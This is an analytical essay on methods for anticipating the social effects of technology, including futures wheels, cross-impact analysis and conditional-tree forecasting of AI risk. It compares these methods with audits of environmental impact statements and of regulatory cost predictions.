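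What participants read before drawing a wheel can also affect the risks they find. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) gave eleven teams of young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, a list of risks to read before they drew a wheel for a companion chatbot. Five teams read risks written by AI practitioners, and six read the same number generated by a network of language models playing people such as parents, regulators and pharmacists. The six teams found more second- and third-order risks. The sample was small, and the study compared only the number and kinds of risks found, which doesn't show that the additional ones were real.

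The same study's results on breadth were less encouraging. The practitioners had produced 244 risks in eight workshops. Using their matching method, Zhou and colleagues found counterparts in the AI systems' output for only 108 of these (44%). They compared the quality of different AI methods using only the matched risks, so the novelty scores reflect ideas that people had also had. One risk with the top novelty score was that users might come to rely too heavily on the chatbot, a harm that the researchers note was already in the literature.

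Designers have also tried to make the wheel quicker to use. Epp, Moesgen and colleagues (2022), in *Reinventing the Wheel*, used four workshops to develop a half-day version called Future Ripples. Participants look for early signs of change, choose a "what if" scenario and map its consequences. The developers concluded from the workshops, including participants' feedback, that the method helps teams imagine varied and plausible futures. They cite earlier studies in which the ordinary wheel produced too much information or left students unsure of their contributions. *Speculating the Impacts of Mediated Social Touch Technology* (2026) applied Future Ripples to devices that convey touch over a distance, and gave experts extra time in later workshops to propose remedies.

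Several other tools help people anticipate harms without drawing a full wheel, and their tests mostly measured the ideas or opinions that people produced:

| Tool | What it does | What its tests found |
|---|---|---|
| AHA! | Generates examples of harm from a description of a planned AI system | Crowd workers and a language model together gave more varied examples than either alone |
| Farsight | Shows people who are writing prompts a branching tree of those affected and possible harms | Users became better at spotting harms unaided |
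| Blip | Collects undesirable consequences of digital technology from published articles | Users listed more consequences, and more varied ones, than from memory or a web search |
| Particip-AI | Surveys the public about future uses of AI and their harms and benefits | Views on whether to develop a use were related to the expected harm of not developing it |
| Participatory scenario writing | Asks people to write short stories about AI's effects | The stories showed which effects different groups have in mind |

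Govers and colleagues reviewed eight AI tools for impact assessment, including AHA! and Farsight, and found that all were for individuals and none had been tested with teams brainstorming.

### Maps and later events

None of these studies compared a consequence map with what later happened. The closest available check is to reread an old wheel. Glenn reproduces one about the future of the videocassette recorder. It described a machine that would obey spoken commands, search remote video libraries, take electronic payment and recommend programmes based on what its owner had watched. Streaming services and smart televisions now do all of this, although the videocassette recorder has almost disappeared.

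That prediction was impressively accurate, but it is a single example and concerns a product's features, which come before any effect on society. Another of Glenn's wheels, about small and cheap communication devices, lists "life more complex" among its second-ring effects. Few people would deny that this came true, but it is hard to imagine what evidence could have shown it to be false.

A proper test would need dated wheels with entries specific enough to check. Researchers could mix the entries with equally plausible ones that no group had proposed, then ask judges who didn't know which were which to decide which had happened. If the wheel's entries came true no more often than the others, the groups would have shown no skill at picking out real consequences. The researchers would also have to list important effects that did occur and count how many the wheel had named.

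Defenders of the method would say the first half of this test measures the wrong thing. Glenn describes the wheel as a creative tool whose results should feed into further thinking, and warns against treating them as predictions. Epp and colleagues likewise say the purpose of foresight is to make people aware of possibilities rather than to predict the most likely future. On this view, a wheel with many entries that never come true is still useful if it also includes the few that matter.

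The reply is reasonable, and it suits the second half of the test. Suppose ten serious harms follow a product's release and a wheel with 125 outer entries had named eight of them. The wheel would be a very good checklist even though it would be a poor forecast. But a claim of breadth depends on coverage, and the evidence on coverage is mixed. The agents overlooked the environment entirely, and seven specialists could think of 19 more risks. The reply also fails once an assessor copies the raters' likelihood scores into a report, because the entries then become predictions.

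Deciding which entries on a long list deserve attention also takes time. Bengston suggests looking for outcomes that are both undesirable and likely, surprising ones that could be catastrophic, and highly uncertain developments that someone should monitor. Monitoring requires the least foresight, since a chatbot's developer can ask users about their friendships without knowing whether the chatbot will strengthen or weaken them.

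## Cross-impact analysis and conditional trees

A futures wheel shows links between consequences, without probabilities for those links. In cross-impact analysis, experts estimate how each event in a set would change the likelihood of the others, and a computer calculates what the estimates imply together.

Cross-impact analysis began as a game called *Future*, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed in the 1960s for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023) describes how it worked. Each card named an uncertain event and gave its probability. Players rolled a die to decide whether the event happened, and if it did, they turned the card over to see how the probabilities of other events had changed.

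Gordon and Helmer developed the idea into a forecasting method in 1966. They did so partly because the Delphi method had no way to analyse how forecast events might affect each other, according to *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis* (Panula-Ontto, 2016). In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own.

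### How the simulation works

Many versions of cross-impact analysis exist. The classic simulation has five steps:

1. Experts list the events that matter and give each an initial probability.
2. They judge how much each event would raise or lower the probability of every other event.
3. A computer picks an event at random and draws a random number to decide whether it happens.
4. The computer adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events, picks another, and continues until it has settled them all.
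5. It restores the initial probabilities and starts again.

*Cross-impact analysis experimentation using two techniques to revise marginal probabilities* (Mphahlele, Olugbara and colleagues, 2011) repeats the process 500 times. The share of runs in which an event happens becomes its revised probability. Each run also produces a scenario, which is a combination of events that happen and events that do not.

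Suppose event A is that most large software firms give junior tasks to coding models by 2028, and event B is that junior hiring falls by a third by 2030. An expert gives A a 60% chance and B a 30% chance. She also gives B a 60% chance if A happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't, and says that B has no effect on A. In about half the runs, the computer decides whether A happens first, and B then happens 40% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1). In the other half, it decides B first, using the initial 30%. Averaging the two gives B a revised probability of about 35%.

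The random order halves the effect of adoption on hiring, even though adoption comes first. An analyst studying a causal chain could instead simulate the events in causal order, which would give 40%.

Five hundred runs are also too few to study rare scenarios. A scenario that occurs in one run in a thousand on average has a 61% chance of never appearing in them. Roponen and Salo make the same point about simulations in general, and note that a scenario too rare to show up may still have severe consequences.

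The method is attractive because experts need to think about only one link at a time. The computer combines their judgments into longer chains, which may show that a seemingly minor event has a large indirect influence. Panula-Ontto also describes how analysts test policies. In the coding example, they could add a subsidy for junior jobs, run the simulation again, and compare the results. But the expert in this example has already made a mistake about one link, and any such mistake carries through to the end of the chain.

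### Judgments that cannot all be true

If A has a 60% chance and B has a 30% chance, the probability of B given A can be at most 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%, so it cannot be 60%. The expert's figures imply a 36% chance that both events happen, which is more than the 30% chance she gave B overall. That leaves a −6% chance that B happens and A does not. Since A has a 40% chance of not happening, the implied probability of B given that A does not happen is −0.06 / 0.4, or −15%.

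This is the conjunction fallacy again, spread over three answers that each look reasonable. The general limits are:

$$\max\left(0,\frac{P(A)+P(B)-1}{P(A)}\right)\leq P(B\mid A)\leq \min\left(1,\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}\right)$$

The lower limit matters when both events are likely. If A and B each have an 80% chance, the chance of B given A must be at least 75%.

Arithmetic can show that the three answers conflict, but not which one is wrong. The expert might decide that her estimate of B was too low and raise it to 40%, which fits her other figures. Or she might lower her estimate of B given A.

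Mphahlele and colleagues' software replaces an impossible conditional probability with the midpoint of the permitted range. Here the range is 0 to 50%, so the software would use 25%, which is below the expert's initial 30% for B. She believed that adoption would double the chance of a fall in hiring, but the replacement figure implies that adoption makes a fall slightly less likely.

Even a mild judgment can trigger this repair. In their larger example, the researchers used scores from −3 to 3, and a score of +1 multiplied an event's odds by four. That would raise B from 30% to 63%, which is above the limit.

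Roponen and Salo instead search for the coherent set of probabilities that best fits what the experts said. Experts state how many times likelier one event becomes if another is known to happen. The multiplier is the same whichever of the two events is known, so experts need to give only half as many. Multipliers that look sensible can still lead to incoherent probabilities. In the researchers' example of an imaginary island planning its electricity supply, the multipliers for nuclear and renewable power look sensible, but the probabilities of all the combinations add up to 101.4% rather than 100%.

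Even coherent judgments about pairs of events may not determine the probability of a whole chain. Suppose three events each have a 50% chance, and knowing about any one of them reveals nothing about any other. The chance that all three happen could still be anything from 0 to 25%. The problem grows quickly as analysts add factors. Eleven factors with three possible outcomes each make 177,147 scenarios, but there are only 495 pairs of outcomes for experts to compare. Roponen and Salo's software settles the remaining probabilities by keeping them close to an even spread, which is a reasonable default but not one that any expert has endorsed. Experts can narrow the range of possible probabilities by saying which factors do not directly affect each other.

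The multipliers also describe associations, which may not be causal. In Roponen and Salo's example, a building's heat alarm and smoke alarm tend to go off together, but neither sets off the other. An analyst testing subsidies for junior jobs therefore needs separate estimates of the subsidies' effects.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Some analysts avoid these problems by not using probabilities. In cross-impact balances, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, experts score how strongly each state of affairs promotes or restricts others. The analyst then looks for scenarios in which all the states are consistent with one another.

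In an invented example with three factors, firms' use of coding models is heavy or light, junior hiring is low or normal, and enrolment in programming courses falls or holds steady. A negative score represents a push towards the opposite state.

| If this is so | Push towards low hiring | Push towards falling enrolment | Push towards heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use is heavy | +2 | +1 | |
| Use is light | −2 | 0 | |
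| Hiring is low | | +2 | +1 |
| Hiring is normal | | −2 | −1 |

The scenario of heavy use, low hiring and falling enrolment is consistent because the total influence on each factor favours the state it has in the scenario. Heavy use pushes hiring down (+2), heavy use and low hiring together push enrolment down (+3), and low hiring encourages heavy use (+1). A scenario with heavy use and normal hiring is inconsistent because heavy use pushes hiring towards low. Of the eight possible combinations, only the first scenario and its exact opposite are consistent.

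Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022), in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argue that methods without probabilities are a problem for risk assessment. A risk assessor usually wants an estimate that may be too high but is not too low, and a list of consistent scenarios cannot provide one. In the example, the analyst would discard the combination of heavy use, normal hiring and steady enrolment, even though it might have a substantial chance of occurring while firms were still working out what the models can do. If a discarded scenario were dangerous, the assessment would leave out its risk.

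Their alternative still uses probabilities but does not require exact ones. Experts can, for example, give a range for how much one event raises the chance of another. The analyst turns each statement into a constraint on the probabilities of all the scenarios and checks that the statements are compatible. A computer then finds the lowest and highest overall risk that the constraints allow.

In the coding example, suppose serious harm occurs only if firms adopt the models and junior hiring also falls. If an assessor knows only that adoption has a 60% chance and a fall in hiring has a 30% chance, the chance of both is between 0 and 30%. If an expert adds that adoption does not make a fall in hiring any less likely, the minimum rises to 18%, but a cautious assessor would still plan for the maximum of 30%.

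That upper limit is cautious only if the statements behind it are true. If adoption really has a 90% chance and a fall in hiring 60%, the chance of both could be as high as 60%. Salo and colleagues illustrate their approach with nuclear waste repositories, where physics constrains much of what can happen. Roponen and Salo add that the approach becomes computationally difficult with many factors and cannot combine statements that contradict each other. They consider methods without probabilities easy to use and well suited to exploration. Using them for that is reasonable if nobody later treats the surviving scenarios as the likely ones.

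### Consistency and accuracy

Most research on cross-impact analysis concerns whether experts' judgments are coherent, but coherent judgments can still be wrong. One expert may give adoption a 90% chance and another 10%, and each can build a coherent set of probabilities around their own figure.

Fixing an inconsistency can improve accuracy, though often only slightly. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set will get a better Brier score whatever happens. The expert gave B a 30% chance and the combination of A and B a 36% chance. Changing both to 33% improves the total score in every case, but by no more than about 0.06, and by only 0.002 if neither event happens. A poorly chosen correction can make the score worse. The midpoint method would cut the combination to 15%, and if both events then happened, the total score would worsen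 from 0.90 to 1.21.

Sensitivity tests check how much the results depend on the analyst's choices. Mphahlele and colleagues, who were helping to plan a South African strategy for computer skills, compared the random simulation with a technique Murray Turoff published in 1972. Turoff's technique repeatedly settles the outcome of the event whose probability is closest to 0 or 1 and then adjusts the probabilities of the rest. The researchers revised the probabilities with each technique and then ranked the events by expected impact.

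With three events, the rankings were identical. With ten, the simulation's ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from the experts' unrevised probabilities, while the ranking from Turoff's technique had a correlation of −0.19. One event that the experts had given an 80% chance came out at 72% in the simulation and 13% under Turoff's technique. A committee's choice of software could therefore change its list of developments to monitor. Staying closer to the experts' views doesn't make the simulation more accurate, and Mphahlele and colleagues declined to say which technique was better.

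*Validating Cross-Impact Analysis in Project Risk Management* (Bañuls, López-Vargas and colleagues, 2016) compared a version of Turoff's method with real events. Two executives of an industrial engineering company chose 13 events that might affect its consulting projects. Four concerned the start of a project, such as whether the team had suitable experience. Five could happen during it, such as the client changing the requirements, and four were outcomes, such as delivery on time. The executives estimated the events' probabilities and how they affected each other.

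The researchers then tested the model on 22 projects that the company carried out in the year after the model was built. Given only the four starting conditions for each project, the model was wrong in 6.35% of its predictions about the other nine events. When the researchers also entered what had happened along the way, it was wrong in 3.57% of its predictions about the four outcomes. The published percentages fit 21 projects better than 22. If there were 21, the extra information reduced the number of wrong predictions about outcomes from five to three, out of 84.

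These error rates are low, but the researchers gave no baseline. The executives' initial probabilities imply that always predicting the likelier result would be wrong about a third of the time, so the model may have had real skill. But if nearly all the projects that year went well, always predicting success would also have produced few errors. The projects had also finished by the time of the comparison, so anyone judging then whether a team had been "suitable" might have been influenced by how the project turned out.

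The conditions were also unusually favourable. The executives had more than 20 years' experience of managing large engineering projects and could consult the company's records. Experts filling in a matrix of a coding model's social effects have no comparable experience.

The evidence for scenario methods more generally is weak. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 works that evaluate scenario planning, a field that includes cross-impact analysis, and found little compelling evidence for the large benefits its advocates often claim. Only one study had measured how using scenarios related to an organisation's performance. It found that British water companies and IT consultancies that used scenarios had higher profits, but profitable firms may have more money to spend on planning. No study had thoroughly checked afterwards whether scenario analysis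 had led organisations to strategies that held up.

The review also discussed a comparison of 22 scenario studies in which none of the model-based exercises included a surprise. A cross-impact matrix has the same weakness, because it can only combine events that somebody put on the list, however many times the computer runs it.

### Conditional trees

In 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried working in the opposite direction, starting with a distant outcome and looking for earlier events that would most change people's estimates of how likely it was. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) starts with the outcome that AI causes the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

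The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each person estimated the probability of the outcome and then suggested events that would change that estimate substantially, usually by raising it. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, and most interviews covered three successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the best questions. They turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions, most with detailed rules for deciding the answer.

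Eight forecasters, all sceptical about the risk, then judged how much each answer would change their view. Seven were official superforecasters and the eighth had a similar record. They spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and later about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts, most of them much more worried, answered smaller selections of the questions.

The forecasters often broke the same coherence limit as the expert in the coding example. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% cannot consistently say that an event with a 10% chance would raise it above 1%. The survey software checked for this and prompted people to revise their answers.

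### The value of an answer

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, the amount by which a forecaster expects to learn about the outcome from the answer. Let *U* be the outcome and *c* the earlier event. The value is

$$VOI = P(c)\,D\big(P(U\mid c),P(U)\big)+P(\text{not }c)\,D\big(P(U\mid \text{not }c),P(U)\big)$$

where *D* measures how far a new probability *q* is from the old one *p*:

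$$D(q,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

This is the mutual information between the event and the outcome, according to the forecaster's beliefs. The researchers divided it by its maximum possible value, which is the value of knowing for certain whether the outcome will happen.

One forecaster's answers show how the calculation works. The question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. He or she gave this a 0.5% chance, and said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. For the average to remain 0.1%, the risk must fall to about 0.05% if the event doesn't happen. The two values of *D* are 0.3666 and 0.00015, so

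$$VOI = 0.005\times0.3666+0.995\times0.00015=0.00198$$

The maximum for somebody starting at 0.1% is 0.00791. The question therefore has 25% of the maximum value, an exceptionally high score.

Yet this forecaster is 99.5% sure the answer will be no, which would lower the estimate only from 0.1% to 0.05%. Nearly all the question's value comes from the 0.5% chance of a yes, which would be very alarming.

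A more ordinary indicator could be informative whether or not the event it tracks occurs. Suppose an assessor gives a shortage of senior engineers by 2036 a 20% chance, and a one-third fall in junior hiring by 2028 a 30% chance. If the fall would raise the chance of a shortage to 45%, its absence must lower that chance to about 9%. The question of whether junior hiring will fall that far has about 16% of the maximum value.

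### Comparison with popular questions

The researchers compared 13 questions drawn from the interviews against ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher with the superforecasters than any of the ten popular questions. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

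The table gives the average share of the maximum value for some of these questions.

| Question | Source | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response does little to reduce the danger | Interviews | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel or other basics by 2030 | Interviews | 3.6% | 1.3% |
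| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years to 2030 | Interviews | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| No capable, demonstrably aligned general AI exists by 2070 | Interviews | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet by 2030 | Forecasting site | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence by 2040 | Forecasting site | 0.1% | 4.2% |

The comparison is biased towards the interview questions, because the same eight forecasters had helped to pick most of the 13 by rating all 75, while the researchers had picked the others mainly for their popularity. People who write questions for forecasting sites are also not usually looking for clues about extinction. Two of the interview questions were drawn at random from the lower-rated half, and the superforecasters gave them 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the best of the popular questions. The experts ranked one popular question,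 about parity with human intelligence, third out of 13.

One person can also dominate the average in such small groups. The question about people losing access to basic services averaged 3.6% among the eight superforecasters, but without the forecaster in the worked calculation it would have averaged about 0.5%.

The interview questions due by 2030 also scored low in absolute terms, averaging about 1.2% of the maximum among superforecasters. They were far better than the popular questions, but a typical one would still leave these forecasters with almost all their uncertainty about 2100. Experts expected to learn more from later events, with averages of 0.6% for questions due by 2030 and 5.9% for those due between 2040 and 2070. If they are right, the most useful warnings will come when there is less time to act on them, as Collingridge feared.

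### Signs and causes

The layers of a conditional tree may not form a causal chain, because McCaslin and colleagues let people name any event that would change their estimate, even if it would not contribute to the outcome. An event may change the estimate only because it reveals something about the world.

Experts said that their estimate of extinction risk would nearly double if AI shut people out of basic services. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why they were so confident that the overall effect would be to increase the risk. The reader pointed out that such an event might show that AI is more dangerous than the experts had thought, but it might also frighten governments into acting, which would reduce the risk.

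The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that this kind of harm might be hard to recover from or might not provoke a strong response. In another of its projects, which included many of the same people, the worried group said a series of AI disasters causing deaths or major damage would lower their estimate, mostly because society would react.

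Conditional trees do not distinguish events that cause a later harm from events that are only signs of it, so a developer cannot use them to judge whether preventing an event would reduce the harm.

### What can be scored so far

Most of the 75 questions have deadlines in 2030 or later, and none appears to have been formally resolved yet. The earliest, due at the end of 2026, requires at least two of three things: published academic reviews written entirely by AI, commercial apps written entirely by AI, and a survey in which most leading authors in mechanical engineering say they could not do their current research without AI. A few more questions are due in 2027, and some of those depend on expert panels' opinions.

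When the 2030 questions resolve, the answers will show whether forecasters gave the earlier events sensible probabilities, but not whether those events were good indicators of extinction risk. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the forecasters for new estimates at that point, to see whether their views change as they predicted. That would be a useful test of how well people can predict changes in their own views, but all of them could update as predicted and still be wrong about the risk.

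Testing the indicators themselves requires an outcome people can observe, preferably many times. The institute has also tried conditional trees on baseball games, and McCaslin and colleagues propose using them in fields where the important questions resolve sooner.

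## Audits of impact assessments in other fields

Governments have required written predictions about the effects of dams, roads and mines since the 1970s, so researchers can compare many of those predictions with what happened. US federal agencies alone wrote 10,475 environmental impact statements in the decade after the National Environmental Policy Act became law, according to Paul Culhane's paper in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). Researchers have audited only a small sample of these documents, and their main results look contradictory.

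### Accuracy in Australia and Britain

In 1991 Ralf Buckley published a national audit of predictions in Australian impact statements. He reviewed 181 statements, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*, and scored the predictions that contained a number, concerned an important effect, and could be checked against monitoring data. Their average accuracy was 44%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

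This does not mean that 44% of the predictions were right. Buckley measured how close each predicted value *P* came to the actual value *A*, by dividing the smaller by the larger:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\min(P,A)}{\max(P,A)}$$

A prediction that a mine will release 100 tonnes of dust a year is 50% accurate if the mine releases either 50 tonnes or 200. An average accuracy of 44% therefore means that a typical prediction was wrong by a factor of about two.

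A British audit seems much more favourable. In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) used site visits, interviews and documents to examine 865 predictions from 28 projects. They could check 488 of them (56%), and judged 383 of those (79%) accurate or nearly accurate.

The 79% is the share of predictions that judges accepted, while Buckley's 44% is an average of how close predictions came to the actual results. If every prediction in an audit were wrong by a factor of two, the average on Buckley's scale would be 50%, but the share accepted could be anything from none to all, depending on what the judges counted as "nearly accurate". Buckley also scored only numerical predictions, and "400 more vehicles a day" is harder to get right than "traffic will increase slightly". Such differences are common. Pinto, Morrison-Saunders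 and colleagues note in *Distilling and applying criteria for best practice EIA follow-up* that each academic audit uses its own method.

The British auditors could not check the other 377 of the 865 predictions, mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague, or the timing was wrong for a check. The share of all 865 that were accurate or nearly so could be anywhere from 44%, if every unchecked prediction was wrong, to 88%, if every one was right. It is 79% only if the unchecked predictions did as well as the checked ones, which seems optimistic. Effects that are slow, diffuse or hard to measure are probably more common among the unchecked predictions, and these effects matter most for a long chain.

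Forecasters also can't learn from their predictions if nobody checks them. The ecologist Joanne Treweek, quoted in Canadian Consulting Engineer, thought the lack of monitoring had "greatly hampered the development of predictive methods".

### Physical, economic and social effects

Culhane audited 29 American projects, ranging from a nuclear power station to a housing estate. Their impact statements contained 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter included a number, and only one gave a numerical probability. Culhane's teams tried to establish the outcome of 239 impacts. They found adequate numerical data for 53% of them and relied on interviews, documents and yes-or-no facts for the rest.

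Only 65 of the 239 forecasts (27%) were close to what happened. Another 64 passed mainly because they were vague. In St Paul, Minnesota, for example, officials wrote that the schools had "sufficient capacity" for children from a new apartment complex. Enrolment at the local school could have doubled without proving the forecast wrong.

Only 15 forecasts were plainly inconsistent with events. One was an assurance that there was "no possibility" of bullets overshooting a firing range next to a new housing estate in Virginia. In 1983, bullets fired by a group of military police hit several of the houses. Overall, Culhane judged the forecasts "not inaccurate", and he chose the double negative deliberately.

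Culhane also rated every forecast from 1 (wrong) to 4 (close) and sorted the results by type of effect. This is the closest these audits come to a test of causal order. The percentages below are calculated from his counts.

| Type of effect | Forecasts | Close to events | Passed mainly because vague | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, such as water quality | 53 | 36% | 23% | 2.83 |
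| Biological | 33 | 24% | 27% | 2.82 |
| Economic | 65 | 14% | 23% | 2.51 |
| Social | 88 | 33% | 32% | 3.00 |

The social forecasts had the best average rating. They should have had the worst if social effects usually come at the end of the chain and forecasts get less accurate further along it. When the vague forecasts are excluded, 48% of the social forecasts were close, compared with 46% of the physical ones.

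However, many of Culhane's "social" effects were only one or two steps removed from the project. One was the vibration that blasting in a Massachusetts harbour would cause in nearby buildings. The Army Corps of Engineers promised to keep it below 0.5 inches per second, slightly less than the 0.52 a contractor measured when a small child jumped on a carpeted floor in one of the houses. Almost every blast stayed below half that limit. How much a blast shakes a nearby building is mostly a matter of physics, so this success shows little about forecasts of hiring or public trust.

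The same harbour project included an economic forecast that failed at its second link. The Corps successfully deepened the channel so that oil companies could replace small tankers with fewer, larger ones. But the number of deep-draught ships fell from 30–50 a year to 15–25, because at about the same time a change in energy policy closed the power station that had been their main customer.

Economic forecasts did worst overall, though Culhane points out that the gap is fairly small compared with the spread of individual ratings. The gap is larger than chance would normally produce among 239 independent forecasts, but these were not independent, since each project supplied about eight. Economic forecasts may have done worse because they depend on how other people respond. Another possible explanation is that agencies used economic benefits to justify their projects, which gave them a motive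 to exaggerate those benefits.

Agencies did best when forecasting their own actions. Their promises to reduce harm, such as monitoring the blasts, had an average rating of 3.28, while forecasts about controversial effects averaged 2.29.

None of these audits reports separate results for indirect or cumulative effects, and one reason is that assessors write little about them that anyone could check. Singh, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally*, reviewed 68 statements from seven countries. They found that few contained a meaningful analysis of how the effects of several developments might interact, for instance by making each other worse. Few reports on mines covered a long enough period for a cautious assessment of water pollution, which can continue long after a mine closes. Assessors mostly decided which effects were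 significant by professional judgment, without explaining their reasoning. They also weakened their promises with phrases such as "where feasible" and "explore the possibility of".

*Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compared the predicted and actual economic benefits of coal mines in British Columbia. It notes that even first-round economic benefits like these are rarely monitored, although officials often treat them as outweighing harm to the environment.

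### Effects that nobody predicted

The British auditors found only six unpredicted impacts in 28 projects, and Culhane's teams found three in 29. EIANZ, the professional institute for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, agrees that assessors rarely miss an impact altogether, though they often get its size wrong.

These counts suggest that surprises are rare among effects that appear early and near the site. Culhane's teams looked for surprises by interviewing people who knew the projects, usually within ten years of the impact statement. One of the three surprises, toxic material stirred up by dredging in Tacoma harbour, was discovered only because later studies had found that the sediment was poisonous. The teams could easily have missed an effect that was spread thinly across a region or took 30 years to appear.

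Larry Thompson and Wayne Wetzel give an older example in the same volume. In the 1850s the American government surveyed routes for a railway to the Pacific, comparing their gradients, snow depth and supplies of fuel. The reports did not mention that the railway might help to wipe out nearly all the bison. Nobody had asked the surveyors for an ecological forecast, so the omission was hardly a failure of forecasting. But an auditor who inspected the track after five years and interviewed the engineers might also have missed the railway's effect on the bison.

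### Wrong predictions that still helped

Some researchers think audits of accuracy measure the wrong thing. Morrison-Saunders (1996), in *EIA auditing to determine environmental management performance*, points out that an assessment could score well by correctly predicting many minor effects while missing one disaster. A prediction of harm can also turn out wrong because someone read it and prevented the harm, which is the kind of self-defeating forecast that worried Merton.

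Morrison-Saunders studied how managers responded to the effects of six developments in Western Australia. The developments' impact assessments contained 340 predictions. He recorded 284 management actions, 92% of which managers had carried out as planned. Of the 75 actual impacts he recorded, 31 needed a response. Managers responded to 28 of these, including 18 that the assessors had predicted wrongly or not at all.

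One of the developments was a seven-metre dam on a seasonal brook. Lampreys swim up the brook from the sea to spawn, and the developers predicted that they would get around the dam by crossing the land beside it, but they could not. The assessment had identified the lampreys' migration as a concern, however, and managers saw that it was failing. They smoothed sharp corners, filled cracks in the dam wall and installed mesh to guide the animals overland. Later monitoring showed that these measures worked. Identifying the right problem was enough for managers to fix it, even though the prediction was wrong.

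The study's numbers make its evidence look stronger than it is. It had no comparison group of similar projects without an assessment, and a competent manager might have helped the lampreys anyway. About 95% of the management actions came from the same pre-construction documents as the predictions, so the close match between them may partly reflect how people write assessments. Managers also responded to some impacts that nobody had predicted. Morrison-Saunders plausibly credits the management systems that the assessments put in place, but if so, staff who watch the site may matter more than a complete list of predicted impacts.

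This is still the most encouraging result for anyone assessing effects several links down the chain. A developer that wrongly expects no change in junior hiring, but surveys it every year, is in much the same position as the dam's managers. However, a fall in hiring would be harder to repair than a dam wall.

### The costs and benefits of regulations

In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, the economists Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) compared predicted and actual costs for 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules. The estimates of total cost were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6.

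For rules from the two main American agencies in the study, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, total costs were often lower than expected because the rule had reduced pollution by less than expected. This suggests that officials had overestimated the benefits too. The price of equipment was a smaller problem, since estimates of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too high about as often as they were too low.

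Suppose officials expect a rule to remove 100,000 tonnes of pollution, with each tonne costing $500 to remove and producing $1,000 in health benefits. If the rule removes only 70,000 tonnes, the cost is $35 million instead of $50 million, and the benefit is $70 million instead of $100 million. This one mistake near the start of the chain made both later estimates 43% too high. But the benefits are still twice the costs, so the decision to adopt the rule was sound.

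Later studies found smaller or more mixed errors. *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation* made 34 comparisons across nine case studies and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. The Cato Institute's *Presume Much*, an article critical of regulators, gives the breakdown for benefits: officials overestimated them by at least 25% in 10 of 22 cases, were fairly accurate in 6 and underestimated them in 6.

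The later study found that estimated benefits were clearly too high in 45% of cases, close to the 48% of rules in the 1999 study whose estimated costs were too high. Health benefits come later in the chain than compliance costs, but these similar rates may not show whether they are harder to predict. The later study's "benefits" include simple effectiveness, such as how far emissions fell, so the comparison may stop well before effects on health.

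An agency can overestimate some costs of a single rule and underestimate others. *Ex Ante Costs versus Ex Post Costs* used records from individual plants to check the EPA's cost estimates for a 1995 rule on large waste incinerators. Equipment to control nitrogen oxides typically cost less than estimated, while equipment to control mercury tended to cost more.

Few rules have had even this much scrutiny. *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023) covers 28 studies of just 13 EPA rules. According to an earlier version, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, only a few of the studies gave information about a rule's total cost. The EPA had trouble in several of its four case studies because companies had bought pollution controls while making other investments. Anyone measuring the effect of a coding model on a firm that is also reorganising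 would face the same difficulty.

In some recent cases, auditors will have no official estimate to check. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) describes an EPA proposal to relax pollution controls at plants that sterilise commercial products. The agency estimated the industry's savings but declined to estimate the health benefits lost through greater exposure to ethylene oxide, which causes cancer.

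### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI assessments share some weaknesses with environmental ones. In both, developers supply much of the information about their own projects, and vague wording makes their predictions hard to prove wrong. The Environment Institute of Australia and New Zealand (EIANZ) suggests that environmental assessors avoid expressing uncertainty partly to appear confident and avoid challenge, and AI companies have the same incentives.

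Environmental and AI assessments are less alike in their subject matter. Environmental assessors often deal with kinds of project that people have built many times. *Environmental impact assessment* (1991) describes a study that compared the organisms at existing marinas with those at natural sites, in an area where a developer wanted to build another marina. An AI developer can study its previous model, but customers buy the new one largely for what the old one couldn't do.

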